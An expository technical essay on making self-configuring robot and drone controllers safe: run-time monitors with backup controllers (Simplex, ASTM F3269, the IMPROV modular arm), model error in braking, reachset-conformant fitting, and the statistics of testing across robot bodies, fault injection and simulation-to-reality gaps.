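A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 metres to stop. The decision module must switch to the backup controller farther from the wall than this because it checks only at intervals. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check that predicts what would happen if the untrusted controller ran for one more interval and the backup then took over. Suppose the interval is 0.1 seconds and the robot can accelerate at up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, it travels 0.105 metres during the interval and reaches 1.1 metres per second, then needs another 0.303 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch when the wall is 0.41 metres away.

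This calculation does not depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so it applies equally to a trained network, code from a language model or a program with a serious bug. It holds only if the backup and the decision module run in every interval. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. If all three parts share an operating system, a crash of that system also stops the backup and the decision module.

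### The aviation version

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, sets out a similar design for drones. ASTM is a standards organisation. Its term for the untrusted part is the complex function, which can be a neural network, a commercial part without aviation-standard development records or even a person. Developers must build the parts around it to whatever level of assurance their safety assessment requires:

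- An input manager checks that sensor readings are in range and consistent with one another.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a threshold set inside the real safety limit.
- One or more recovery functions can keep the aircraft safe.
- A switch connects either the complex function or a recovery function to the aircraft.

ASTM's main example is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force has fitted a version of it to its F-16s. Here the pilot is the complex function and flies the aircraft nearly all the time. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control and flies a fixed manoeuvre, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a roll followed by a pull. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

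Under the ASTM practice, this protection covers only conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the danger and at least one recovery function works. For example, if a drone's monitor works up to 20 metres per second but its recovery function works only up to 15, the protection ends at 15. ASTM requires designers to calculate this coverage and ensure that the system operates only within it.

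Designers also have to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A threshold that is too cautious causes false alarms and may make control switch rapidly back and forth. ASTM also says that designers should not use the arrangement to make up for a badly designed complex function.

One advantage is that developers can upgrade the complex function after the initial approval with few changes to the approval. This would suit a self-configuring controller, which generates a new program for each body. However, the practice expects designers to determine the safety limits and thresholds during design. The limits may vary in flight, but designers still need a rule for calculating them, and the makers of a controller for unfamiliar aircraft don't know which aircraft to base that rule on.

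### Why the backup needs a model of the body

Suppose the four-rotor box is descending at 5 metres per second when its recovery function levels the aircraft and applies full thrust. If full thrust is twice the aircraft's weight, the net deceleration equals gravity and the aircraft stops in 1.3 metres. If someone attaches a load that adds a third to the weight, full thrust is only 1.5 times the new weight. The net deceleration halves, and the aircraft needs 2.5 metres to stop.

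The safety monitor therefore needs the rotors' maximum thrust relative to the aircraft's weight before it can set a threshold. It would normally get this figure from the self-model, which the recovery function also needs to steer, so a badly fitted self-model could disable the protection along with the generated program.

The makers could avoid the self-model by setting the threshold for the weakest admissible aircraft. If the list includes aircraft with a maximum thrust of only 1.2 times their weight, the recovery needs 6.4 metres. The box would then interrupt many safe descents by stronger aircraft, and it would still have to determine how to steer.

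*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that run-time checks can remove the need to prove the backup controller safe beforehand. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. The architecture treats both the main controller and the backup as black boxes, but the checks still need a model of how the aircraft moves to predict whether a command will cause a collision.

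*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the backup can recover. Its method constructs the regions containing these states at runtime, but from information that engineers identify at design time.

Robot arms are easier to protect than aircraft because they can usually stop and stay still. According to *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), researchers often make arms safe by exploiting features such as braking manoeuvres and a single chain of links, rather than applying general methods. The modular arm IMPROV uses both features. It also builds the model for its safety check each time someone assembles it.

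### How IMPROV programs itself

Althoff and colleagues built IMPROV from the parts of a commercial six-joint arm and links of their own design. It has joint modules, which contain motors, and link modules, which only extend the arm. They disabled the commercial arm's built-in controllers so that their software could command the motor currents directly. Each module stores data on its shape, mass, balance and connections. The researchers took most of these data from design files and data sheets, and measured the friction and rotor inertia of each joint.

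After assembly, a central computer collects the data and builds three models. The kinematic model gives the position of every part for any set of joint angles. Engineers usually describe an arm with the Denavit-Hartenberg convention, which uses four numbers per joint but leaves some choices open when two joint axes are parallel or cross. Software needs a rule to make these choices, so Althoff and colleagues set a fixed rule for each ambiguous case and added two parameters to the convention.

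The dynamic model predicts the torque that each movement needs. The computer first merges all the parts between two joints into one rigid link. For example, if a 2-kilogram part has its centre of mass 0.1 metres from the joint and a 1-kilogram part has its centre of mass at 0.4 metres, the merged link weighs 3 kilograms and has its centre of mass at 0.2 metres. The computer calculates the link's resistance to turning from the same data. The third model is geometric and detects collisions using the shapes of the arm and any object in the gripper.

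The dynamic model has the form

M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) + f(q̇) + g(q) = u,

where q is the list of joint positions and u the list of motor torques or forces. The terms on the left represent inertia, the effects of the joints' motion on one another, friction and gravity. One of the controllers that IMPROV can generate uses the model to cancel these effects:

u = M(q)(q̈_d + K_D ė + K_P e) + c(q, q̇) + f(q̇) + g(q).

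Here e is the difference between the desired position q_d and the actual one. If the model is correct, the error obeys ë + K_D ė + K_P e = 0, like a damped spring. The gains K_P and K_D don't depend on the arm's shape, so a person can choose them once for every assembly. In one comparison, Althoff and colleagues chose a natural frequency of 50 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.65, which gives K_P = 2,500 and K_D = 65.

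The researchers compared these controllers with a simpler method that controls each joint separately without a model. The simpler method worked satisfactorily on one assembly, but its errors grew sharply when they rearranged the modules without retuning it, and it was sometimes unstable on arms with more joints. The generated controllers performed about equally well across the assemblies tested. This is good evidence that the self-programming works, though all the assemblies used the same family of carefully measured modules.

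IMPROV can also search for the best arrangement of modules for a task. In one simulated task with an obstacle, it found arms that could reach the goal, while the software found no collision-free movement for three commercial arms. In another, a balanced IMPROV design took 2.23 seconds and used 10.0 joules, compared with 2.17 seconds and 18.6 joules for the fastest commercial arm, though the simulation ignored energy losses in the motors. The search can produce arms with shapes that nobody sells and that no safety engineer has therefore examined.

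### How IMPROV verifies each movement

The safety check is meant to ensure that the arm is at rest before anyone can touch it. The software calculates a person's reachable set, which contains every position their body could reach within a given time, and checks that the arm stays outside it. It doesn't try to predict what the person will do.

The calculation needs limits on human movement. If a hand is at y(0) and can move no faster than v_max, then after a time t it is somewhere in a ball around y(0) with radius

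r = δ + v_max t,

where δ is the measurement error. A second ball uses the hand's current velocity and its maximum acceleration. Both balls contain every possible position, so the arm is safe if it avoids either of them. The software joins the balls for the shoulder, elbow and wrist into capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, to enclose the arm. In parallel, it makes a separate prediction from the limits of the person's joints. This can be tighter, but it fails in some poses, such as when the arm is straight.

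The software plans each short piece of movement together with a stop that would follow it. The proof that the arm always has a safe stop available is by induction:

1. At the start, the arm is at rest. The software plans the first piece of movement and a stop from the end of it. The arm moves only if the software can verify that both avoid the person's reachable set.
2. While the arm carries out one piece, the software plans the next piece and a new stop from its end. If it verifies both in time, the arm continues.
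3. If it finds a possible collision or runs out of time, the arm carries out the stop that the software verified in the previous round.

The arm starts with a verified stop. For each new piece of movement, it either gains a new verified stop or uses the one it has, so it always has one. This argument doesn't depend on the number of joints or the shape of the arm, so it also applies to a new assembly. It doesn't depend on the quality of the planned movement either. If the computer that plans new movements fails, the arm still has a verified stop stored, although the motors and their controllers must be able to carry it out.

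The arm stays on its planned path as it stops, so people can predict where it will go. It need not stop completely, because the software keeps searching for a safe way to resume. When a person stays nearby, the arm tends to settle at a speed the software can verify as safe.

Calculating and checking the human's reachable set takes about 124 microseconds with the joint-based method and 4 microseconds with the capsules. The arm updates its plan every 2,000 microseconds, so the checks use only a small part of the available time. The data connection to the motors limited an arm with six joints to 500 updates a second. The calculation and checking times exclude delays from the cameras and communication, for which Althoff and colleagues allowed 10 milliseconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 centimetres in that time.

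### What the user study measured

Althoff and colleagues tested whether the checks let the robot do more work. Thirty people aged 22 to 30 fetched puzzle pieces from the robot's workspace and assembled them on another table. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work with either the self-verifying robot or one that stopped whenever someone entered a fixed safety zone. Each person did the task 12 times over three sessions.

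The robot's median idle time was 36 per cent lower with self-verification. This difference was statistically significant and changed little with practice. The time people took did not differ significantly.

The Technical University of Munich, where Althoff works, misreported the result in its press release. *Safe, low-cost, modular, self-programming robots* (2019) says that the robots take 36 per cent less time to complete their tasks, but the 36 per cent reduction in the study was in idle time. If a robot with a fixed zone is idle for 20 minutes in every 100, this reduction would save about 7 minutes, so the robot would work for 87 minutes instead of 80, or 9 per cent more.

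The study also assumed that people move no faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from an international safety standard. The fixed zone used the same figure, so the comparison was fair. But when the researchers checked their model against recordings of human movement, they found that the assumed maximum speed would have to be 14 metres per second to cover all the recorded motion. The recordings included sport and acrobatics. The main paper says the researchers left these out of the analysis, but its supplement says they considered them, so it's unclear how much ordinary work contributed to the figure.

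The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the robot needs 0.2 seconds to stop and the cameras locate a resting hand to within 4 centimetres and 0.4 metres per second. The safe distance for each assumption is:

| Assumption about the hand | Distance it could cover in 0.2 s, including measurement error |
|---|---|
| No faster than 2 m/s | 0.44 m |
| No faster than 14 m/s | 2.84 m |
| Acceleration no more than 50 m/s² | 1.12 m |

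The acceleration limit that contained the recorded arm movements was 50 m/s². A robot using the limits supported by the recordings would often have to stop earlier than the one in the study, so it might have a smaller advantage over a fixed zone based on the 2 m/s assumption.

### What the guarantee leaves out

IMPROV works only for arms that form a single chain of links. It generates the controller that follows a path, but people or other software have to specify the task. Althoff and colleagues did not reassemble the arm during the user study, but in a separate demonstration, arms with six and eight joints stopped before a person reached them.

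The guarantee covers contact only while the arm is moving, so a person may still walk into an arm at rest. The cameras tracked reflective markers on each participant's body, so the check can't protect a visitor who isn't wearing them. The model of human movement covers only adults, because children are not allowed to work in factories.

Althoff and colleagues suggest that certifiers could approve the self-verification software once instead of approving each new robot. This is a strong advantage if one proof covers every assembly. However, the software takes the module data as given, so approving the software would not show that a particular module stores the correct value for its mass or that its motor still delivers the torque listed on its data sheet.

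Later work has relaxed some of the restrictions on movement. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety check that lets a moving robot touch people if its kinetic energy is below the pain and injury thresholds for the body part concerned. The check does not require a predefined path. In the experiments, the robot met the contact limits and performed significantly better than with existing methods. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass, so if the arm is 25 per cent heavier than in its model, its real kinetic energy is 25 per cent higher than the verified figure.

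Althoff writes in *Ensuring Flexibility and Safety through Self-Programming Modular Robots* that RobCo, a start-up from his research group, is putting the concept of self-programming modular robots into practice. He does not say that RobCo's robots also use self-verification. He argues that users need both to get the full benefit of a modular arm, because an arm without self-verification needs a safety cage, which takes away much of its flexibility.

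### When the brakes are weaker than the model

The induction proof assumes that the robot will stop as planned. Althoff and colleagues tested their human model against recordings, but they validated the robot model mainly by comparing predicted and measured torques. The torques matched well, but this does not establish a limit on the model's error.

Return to the robot moving at 1 metre per second. Its self-model gives a braking deceleration of 2 m/s², so the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 0.25 metres. The designer adds a margin of 3 centimetres, and the monitor approves any movement that leaves 0.28 metres free. But suppose the robot's moving mass is 10 kilograms instead of the 8 in its model, perhaps because it has picked up a load. The same braking force now produces only 1.6 m/s², and the robot needs

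1²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.31 metres.

The monitor has approved an unsafe movement. After 0.28 metres, the robot is still moving at 0.32 metres per second, almost a third of its original speed. Every step of the proof is valid and the backup works as the designer intended, but the monitor and the planner both use the same wrong number.

A larger margin would help, but the designer needs some basis for choosing it. A margin of 3 centimetres covers braking down to 1.79 m/s², about 11 per cent below the modelled value. Doubling the margin would still leave it about 3 millimetres too small for this load, because the exact stopping distance is 0.3125 metres. Tripling it would cover this load, but not a moving mass of 11 kilograms. Larger margins also make the robot stop more often when there is no danger.

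### Fitting a model that contains every measurement

One reply is to build the error into the model. Instead of predicting one movement, the model predicts a set of possible movements, and engineers enlarge the set until it contains everything they have measured. A model with this property is reachset conformant. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, state the fitting problem as

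minimise the total size of R_m(t) over all tests m and times t,

subject to y_m(t) ∈ R_m(t) for every m and t.

Here y_m(t) is what the sensors measured in test m, and R_m(t) is the set that the model predicts for the same starting state and commands. The condition makes the predicted sets large enough to contain the measurements, and the minimisation keeps them as small as the condition allows. Without the minimisation, the sets could include every conceivable movement, and no robot could then prove that it was safe to move.

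This differs from ordinary fitting, which looks for the best average. Suppose the robot makes five test stops and measures decelerations of 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 m/s². A least-squares fit gives the average, while a conformant model keeps the whole range and the monitor uses its weakest value:

| Braking value | Deceleration | Stopping distance from 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original self-model | 2.0 m/s² | 0.250 m |
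| Average of five test stops | 1.9 m/s² | 0.263 m |
| Weakest of five test stops | 1.7 m/s² | 0.294 m |
| True value with the heavier load | 1.6 m/s² | 0.313 m |

The conformant monitor would block the movement with 0.28 metres free. But if the robot made all five test stops without the extra load, the monitor would allow a movement with 0.30 metres free, and the loaded robot would hit the obstacle at 0.2 metres per second.

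Conformant fitting also treats unusual readings differently. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work on robot arms that assumed a noise limit and then looked for a model consistent with all the data. The software often found no such model, so researchers had to raise the noise limit by hand, and they excluded some readings as outliers. In a safety check, an excluded outlier could be an unusually weak stop, which may be the most important reading in the data.

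A conformant model limits where the robot can be at each moment, which is enough to rule out collisions, but it restricts sequences of events less tightly. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum at rest that a disturbance displaces to the left or right. The model's sets of possible positions correctly include both sides at each of the next two time steps. However, the sets alone would also allow the pendulum to be on the left at one step and on the right at the next, which the real pendulum cannot do. Proving a rule about the order of events requires a stricter kind of conformance, usually with larger sets.

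Contact with objects is harder to model because a robot's behaviour changes abruptly when it touches something. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, added uncertainty to both the motion and the moment when contact begins or ends. They fitted such models to two three-joint robots and report that the method could substantially reduce testing in industry.

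The main difficulty for a self-configuring controller is that nobody has measured its new body. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) could help, because it proves that combining conformant models of the parts gives a conformant model of the whole, whether the parts work in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. An arm with six positions and four possible modules for each has 4,096 arrangements, but engineers would need to test only 24 combinations of module and position.

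They demonstrated the method on a test bench for car brakes. A modular arm could be harder, because the load on each joint depends on the pose and weight of everything beyond it. The tests of each module would have to cover the full range of these loads. Any gap in a module's model is also a gap in the combined model. If each of six module models has a 1 per cent chance of missing the real behaviour, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 6 per cent.

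According to the same paper, engineers can enlarge the uncertainty set immediately after a design change, then take new measurements and fit it again. After someone replaces a module, a robot could similarly work slowly with wide margins until it has made enough test stops with nobody in reach. Before the new measurements exist, someone would still have to decide how much to widen the margins.

No finite number of tests can show that the set contains everything the robot might do. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff calculate limits on the probability that new behaviour falls outside it. In the braking example, if all stops are independent and happen under the same conditions, the sixth stop has a one-in-six chance of being weaker than all five test stops. After 1,000 tests, the chance for the next stop is about one in 1,000. A robot that then stops 1,000 times a day would brake more weakly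 than in any test about once a day, though often only slightly.

These probabilities apply only while conditions stay the same. A heavier load, a worn brake or a module whose stored mass is wrong changes those conditions, and the old measurements then no longer provide a bound on the error. The robot can compare each real stop with the predicted set and slow down after one falls outside it, but the first such stop may happen when a person is in the way.

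## Deciding what to test and how much

A tester who wants to find a weak brake before it hurts anyone has to vary the robot's body and control program as well as its movements, because the program changes with the body and, in the four-rotor box, with every launch.

### Choosing the bodies

The campaign starts with a written definition of the admissible bodies. For the four-rotor box, this could be any aircraft with four upward-facing rotors, motor lags between 15 and 60 milliseconds, and a maximum thrust of at least 1.2 times its weight. The tester then needs a rule for drawing aircraft from that population. Sampling evenly across the range tests the whole definition, but if nine out of ten customers own small racing drones, the failure rate won't match what customers experience. Sampling in proportion to what customers own fixes that but may leave out heavy, slow aircraft altogether. A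 tester can do both and report the two rates separately.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained one small network on 1,000 sampled simulated quadrotors, then tested it on 10 real ones. The real quadrotors weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms and had different frames, motors, propellers and autopilots, an unusually wide range for real tests. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) reports a 96 per cent success rate for another controller on simulated quadrotors whose shapes were sampled using RAPTOR's method. However, the researchers first restricted the aircraft's mass and motor response to the ranges used in training, so the 96 per cent applies only to quadrotors within those ranges.

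### What a run without failures shows

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 57 | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

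For more than about 30 trials without a failure, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper bound on the failure rate. Claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the Delft group's 57 launches would have raised their bound from 5.1 to 8.1 per cent. If the makers then correct the fault, the count strictly starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different generator.

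The bound applies only to what the tester sampled, which for the Delft launches was a single aircraft. If a tester draws 20 aircraft at random and the box works on all of them, it could still fail on up to 14 per cent of admissible aircraft.

The bodies must also be independent. Twenty arms assembled from the same six physical modules are not, because a module with an incorrect stored mass would affect every arm that contains it. If those six modules are good, all 20 arms may pass even if other modules from the factory are faulty.

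### Many bodies or many trials

Suppose a generator always works on 90 per cent of admissible aircraft and always fails on the other 10 per cent. A tester who picks one aircraft and launches it 1,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of recording 1,000 successes. If the tester then treated these launches as 1,000 independent samples of the population, they would calculate an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

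Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, derive a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. They applied it to randomly arranged furniture, but it works equally well for bodies. With K bodies and J trials on each, the variance of the measured success rate is

(σ² + B/J) / K.

Here σ² is the variance of the true success rate from one body to another, and B is the average variance of a single trial on a given body. Extra trials on the same bodies reduce only the second term. For example, suppose the average success rate is 90 per cent and the rates of individual aircraft typically differ from it by 20 percentage points. Then σ² is 0.04 and B is 0.05, and a tester can divide 200 launches in several ways:

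| Aircraft | Launches of each | Typical error in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20.1 points |
| 10 | 20 | 6.5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 4.7 points |
| 200 | 1 | 2.1 points |

With ten aircraft, even an unlimited number of launches would leave an error of 6.3 points. But building 200 aircraft is expensive. If preparing another aircraft costs as much as c launches, the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy is to launch each one √(cB/σ²) times, which is five times when c = 20.

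Gläßer and colleagues' experiment shows how misleading a few configurations can be. Two robots, in laboratories in different countries, made 568 attempts to open doors and drawers on IKEA shelves with randomly chosen inserts, with six to eight shelf arrangements for each robot and task. On the same arrangements, the Spot robot succeeded with 92.7 per cent of drawers and the Stretch robot with 58.1 per cent. But Spot scored only 65.0 per cent on one small set of arrangements and Stretch scored 70.7 per cent on another, so comparing just those two sets would have wrongly ranked Stretch above Spot.

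Some safety claims concern individual bodies instead of the average. Suppose the makers want to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 95 per cent of admissible aircraft fail in fewer than 1 per cent of launches. Each aircraft tested must complete 299 launches without a failure, and 62 aircraft must pass, for a total of 18,538 launches. The figure of 62 allows for the chance that a bad aircraft passes by luck.

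### Sample sizes in recent robot studies

Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on methods for controlling robot hands. Of the 89 that included experiments on real robots, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among 39 papers that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common was ten. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, found that 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. Arkhangelskiy works for a robotics company and proposes a different method, but the two surveys found similar trial counts.

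According to *RoboLab* (2026), ten trials with a success rate near 50 per cent give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. The paper recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 356 independent trials of each controller. Many published differences between controllers could therefore be due to chance.

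Trials also often depend on one another. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes factory simulations in which each job starts from the state the previous job left behind, so the tester has to count whole runs instead of jobs. Ten launches with the same worn propeller aren't independent either. For objects that a robot has never handled, Abuelsamen argues that the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts, and proposes 93 objects for a result accurate to within 10 points. The same reasoning applies to robot bodies, although nobody has yet run Abuelsamen's full test procedure.

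A tester can save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient, if the statistical method allows repeated checks. Graded scores also help because they separate a near miss from a complete failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines the two ideas. Abuelsamen cites a comparison that needed 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with graded scores. Graded scores are useful for choosing between two generators, but less useful for estimating a 1-in-1,000 crash rate, because the tester would have to extrapolate from the height lost in ordinary launches to a launch worse than any in the sample.

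### Failure rates too low to test

Airliners need much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just meets this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

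Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. One is to correct faults as they appear and project future reliability from the improvement. For one program, the projection reached the target only after 23 corrections, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The other is to run three separately written programs and let them vote. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if a shared weakness makes two fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

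The problem is worse for a self-configuring controller. Operating hours from ten thousand copies of ordinary software can be added together because every copy runs the same program. Self-configuring controllers on different aircraft run programs with different parameters, so their combined hours are evidence about the generator only if the aircraft represent the admissible population.

Systems that rarely receive input are a partial exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. Configuration can be that rare, and a computer could run the fitting software on stored or simulated sensor readings at high speed. However, the simulated readings would have to match those of real aircraft, and the exception doesn't cover the generated program, which runs many times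 a second in flight.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is somewhat more optimistic, arguing that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. The makers of the box can use tests to support a claim of about 1 failure in 1,000 launches. A claim of a much lower failure rate would have to rest mainly on proofs and enforced limits.

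### Combinations of modules

Random sampling can miss rare combinations of parts. If an arm has six positions and each can hold any of eight types of module, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 possible assemblies. Testing them all at ten minutes each would take about five years without a break.

A covering array is a subset of the possible tests that includes every combination of a chosen number of settings at least once. Take an arm with three positions and two types of module, A and B. It has eight possible assemblies, but four of them, AAA, ABB, BAB and BBA, cover every pair of module choices for any two positions. These four leave out BBB, so if B is a heavy module and three of them overload the motor at the base, all four tests will pass despite the fault.

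For the larger arm, any two positions have 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs of modules, and each assembly contains only one of them. The tester therefore needs at least 64 assemblies. Known mathematical constructions achieve this minimum and the others in the table:

| What the tests cover | Fewest assemblies |
|---|---|
| Every module type in every position | 8 |
| Every pair of choices | 64 |
| Every three choices together | 512 |
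| Every four choices together | 4,096 |
| Every assembly | 262,144 |

If a fault requires particular modules in three positions, the 64 assemblies have only a one-in-eight chance of including that combination, because there are 512 ways to fill three positions.

Most faults in ordinary software depend on only a few settings. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that, in a web server, a single value triggered about 40 per cent of failures, a combination of two values triggered another 30 per cent, and three or fewer values accounted for almost 90 per cent. Pairwise tests would therefore have caught about 30 per cent of those failures only by chance.

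Physical faults may well depend on more modules in combination. An arm's base motor, for example, may overload only when all the outer positions hold heavy modules. A tester should add such extreme assemblies by hand, including the heaviest arm, the longest arm, and the arm with the weakest motor under the greatest load. Some assemblies are impossible, such as an arm with a gripper in the middle. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* notes that free software from NIST, the US standards institute, can generate covering arrays that exclude such combinations.

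### Faults to introduce on purpose

A correctly assembled body tests only part of the controller's job. The tester also has to introduce faults and decide beforehand what the right response is. For the four-rotor box, the list could be:

| Fault | How to create it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped actuators | Exchange the wires of two motors | Measure the new arrangement and fly normally |
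| Reversed sensor | Reverse the sign of one gyroscope axis | Detect a conflict with the accelerometer when a person tilts the aircraft, and refuse to fly |
| Dead channel | Disconnect one motor | Identify the output that has no effect, and refuse |
| Added delay | Hold back the gyroscope readings by 5, 10 and 20 milliseconds | Reduce the gains, or refuse if the delay is over the limit |
| Duplicate device | Connect two sensors with the same serial number | Report the conflict and use neither until a person resolves it |
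| False descriptor | Supply a data sheet with the wrong units | Detect that the measured motion contradicts it, and refuse |
| Inadmissible body | Fit a rotor that spins the wrong way | Refuse while the aircraft is still on its tether |
| Change during motion | Drop a hanging weight in flight | Detect that the self-model is wrong, then land or refit it |

A test's result can depend on when the fault occurs. A box that saves its table G and reuses it would handle swapped wires correctly on its first flight. If someone swaps them after a successful flight, the same box would use the old table and could crash. The tester should therefore run the test on both a new box and one that has already flown.

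Combining faults in one test can save time, but one fault may hide another. If the box refuses to fly because a motor is disconnected, the tester can't learn from that run how it handles a delay. Faults that should make the box refuse to fly need their own tests, while those it should overcome, such as swapped wires and a short delay, can share a test.

*HORIZON* (2026) describes tests of some similar changes on a real four-legged robot. The researchers locked a rear knee, put stilts on all four legs or only the hind ones, and added loads that moved. These are demanding tests of a changed body, but a self-configuring controller also needs tests with incorrect wiring and false descriptors.

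### Scoring refusals

A controller that refuses every aircraft never crashes, so counting crashes alone would give it a perfect score. Suppose a tester tries the box on 100 admissible aircraft and 50 inadmissible ones, with these results:

| | Flew safely | Refused in time | Crashed or refused too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 admissible aircraft | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| 50 inadmissible aircraft | 3 | 45 | 2 |

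The box crashed or refused too late on 5 per cent of admissible aircraft and needlessly refused another 15 per cent. It also failed to refuse 5 of the 50 inadmissible aircraft (10 per cent) in time. Three of these five flew safely but still count as errors, because the makers have no evidence that the box can control such aircraft reliably.

These rates should stay separate. Among the admissible aircraft that the box did not refuse in time, it succeeded with 80 out of 85, or 94 per cent. A more cautious version that refused 40 admissible aircraft, flew 59 and crashed one would raise that rate to 98 per cent, but it would fly far fewer of the aircraft it was built for. Measuring correct refusals also takes a large sample, because 60 in a row would still be consistent with the box accepting almost 5 per cent of inadmissible aircraft.

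The tester should also record when and why the controller refused, because a refusal is safe on the bench but not after a launch. A refusal for the wrong reason is also a concern, because if the controller reports a dead motor when the real fault is a reversed gyroscope, a technician may replace the motor and try again.

### What simulation and held-out bodies add

Simulation lets a tester try far more robot bodies than anyone could build. None of the Delft group's 1,000 simulated aircraft failed. If they were a random sample, that result would put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent, but only for aircraft that behave as the simulator's equations predict.

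Held-out bodies are those that the makers did not use to train or adjust the generator, such as the simulated robots that Ai and colleagues set aside. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested a walking controller on 12 humanoid robots excluded from its training and compared it with controllers trained for each robot. The specialised controllers performed somewhat better, so the comparison also showed how much performance was lost by using a general controller.

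Held-out bodies become less useful each time the makers examine the failures and change the generator, because the changes adapt the generator to those bodies. Gläßer and colleagues avoid this by drawing new configurations at test time. They also require a central service to handle the results, so that nobody can quietly omit the bad ones.

To measure the gap between simulation and hardware, researchers run the same controllers in both and compare their success rates in three main ways. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. Mean maximum rank violation measures how serious the ranking errors are, and it is zero when simulation ranks the controllers in the same order as hardware.

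*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five vision-language-action models on a real arm and in three simulators. The average Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for the worst simulator and 0.79 for the best. The researchers made only five real attempts for each combination of model, task and type of disturbance. With only five models, a single correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so these figures are rather uncertain.

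A simulator's success rates can correlate closely with real ones and still be wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator ranked three types of controller correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but its success rates were 7 to 14 points below the real ones in all but one case. That simulator was too pessimistic, but one that was too optimistic by the same amount would have had an equally high correlation and could have hidden dangerous failures.

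An overall correlation can also hide large errors on individual tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real attempts to pick up objects, but its results for opening and closing things were less certain. *X2Real* (2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.74 for success rates, yet the robot put glasses on a shelf successfully in 70 per cent of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. The researchers consider their simulator adequate for evaluating real robots. That may be reasonable for average performance, but a safety assessor would need to know for which tasks its predictions are wrong.

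These studies mostly compare controllers, but the makers of a self-configuring controller need to compare the bodies it runs on. They should check whether the same aircraft fail in simulation and in reality. If simulation gives the right overall failure rate but predicts failures on the wrong aircraft, they can't use it to set the limits of the admissible range.

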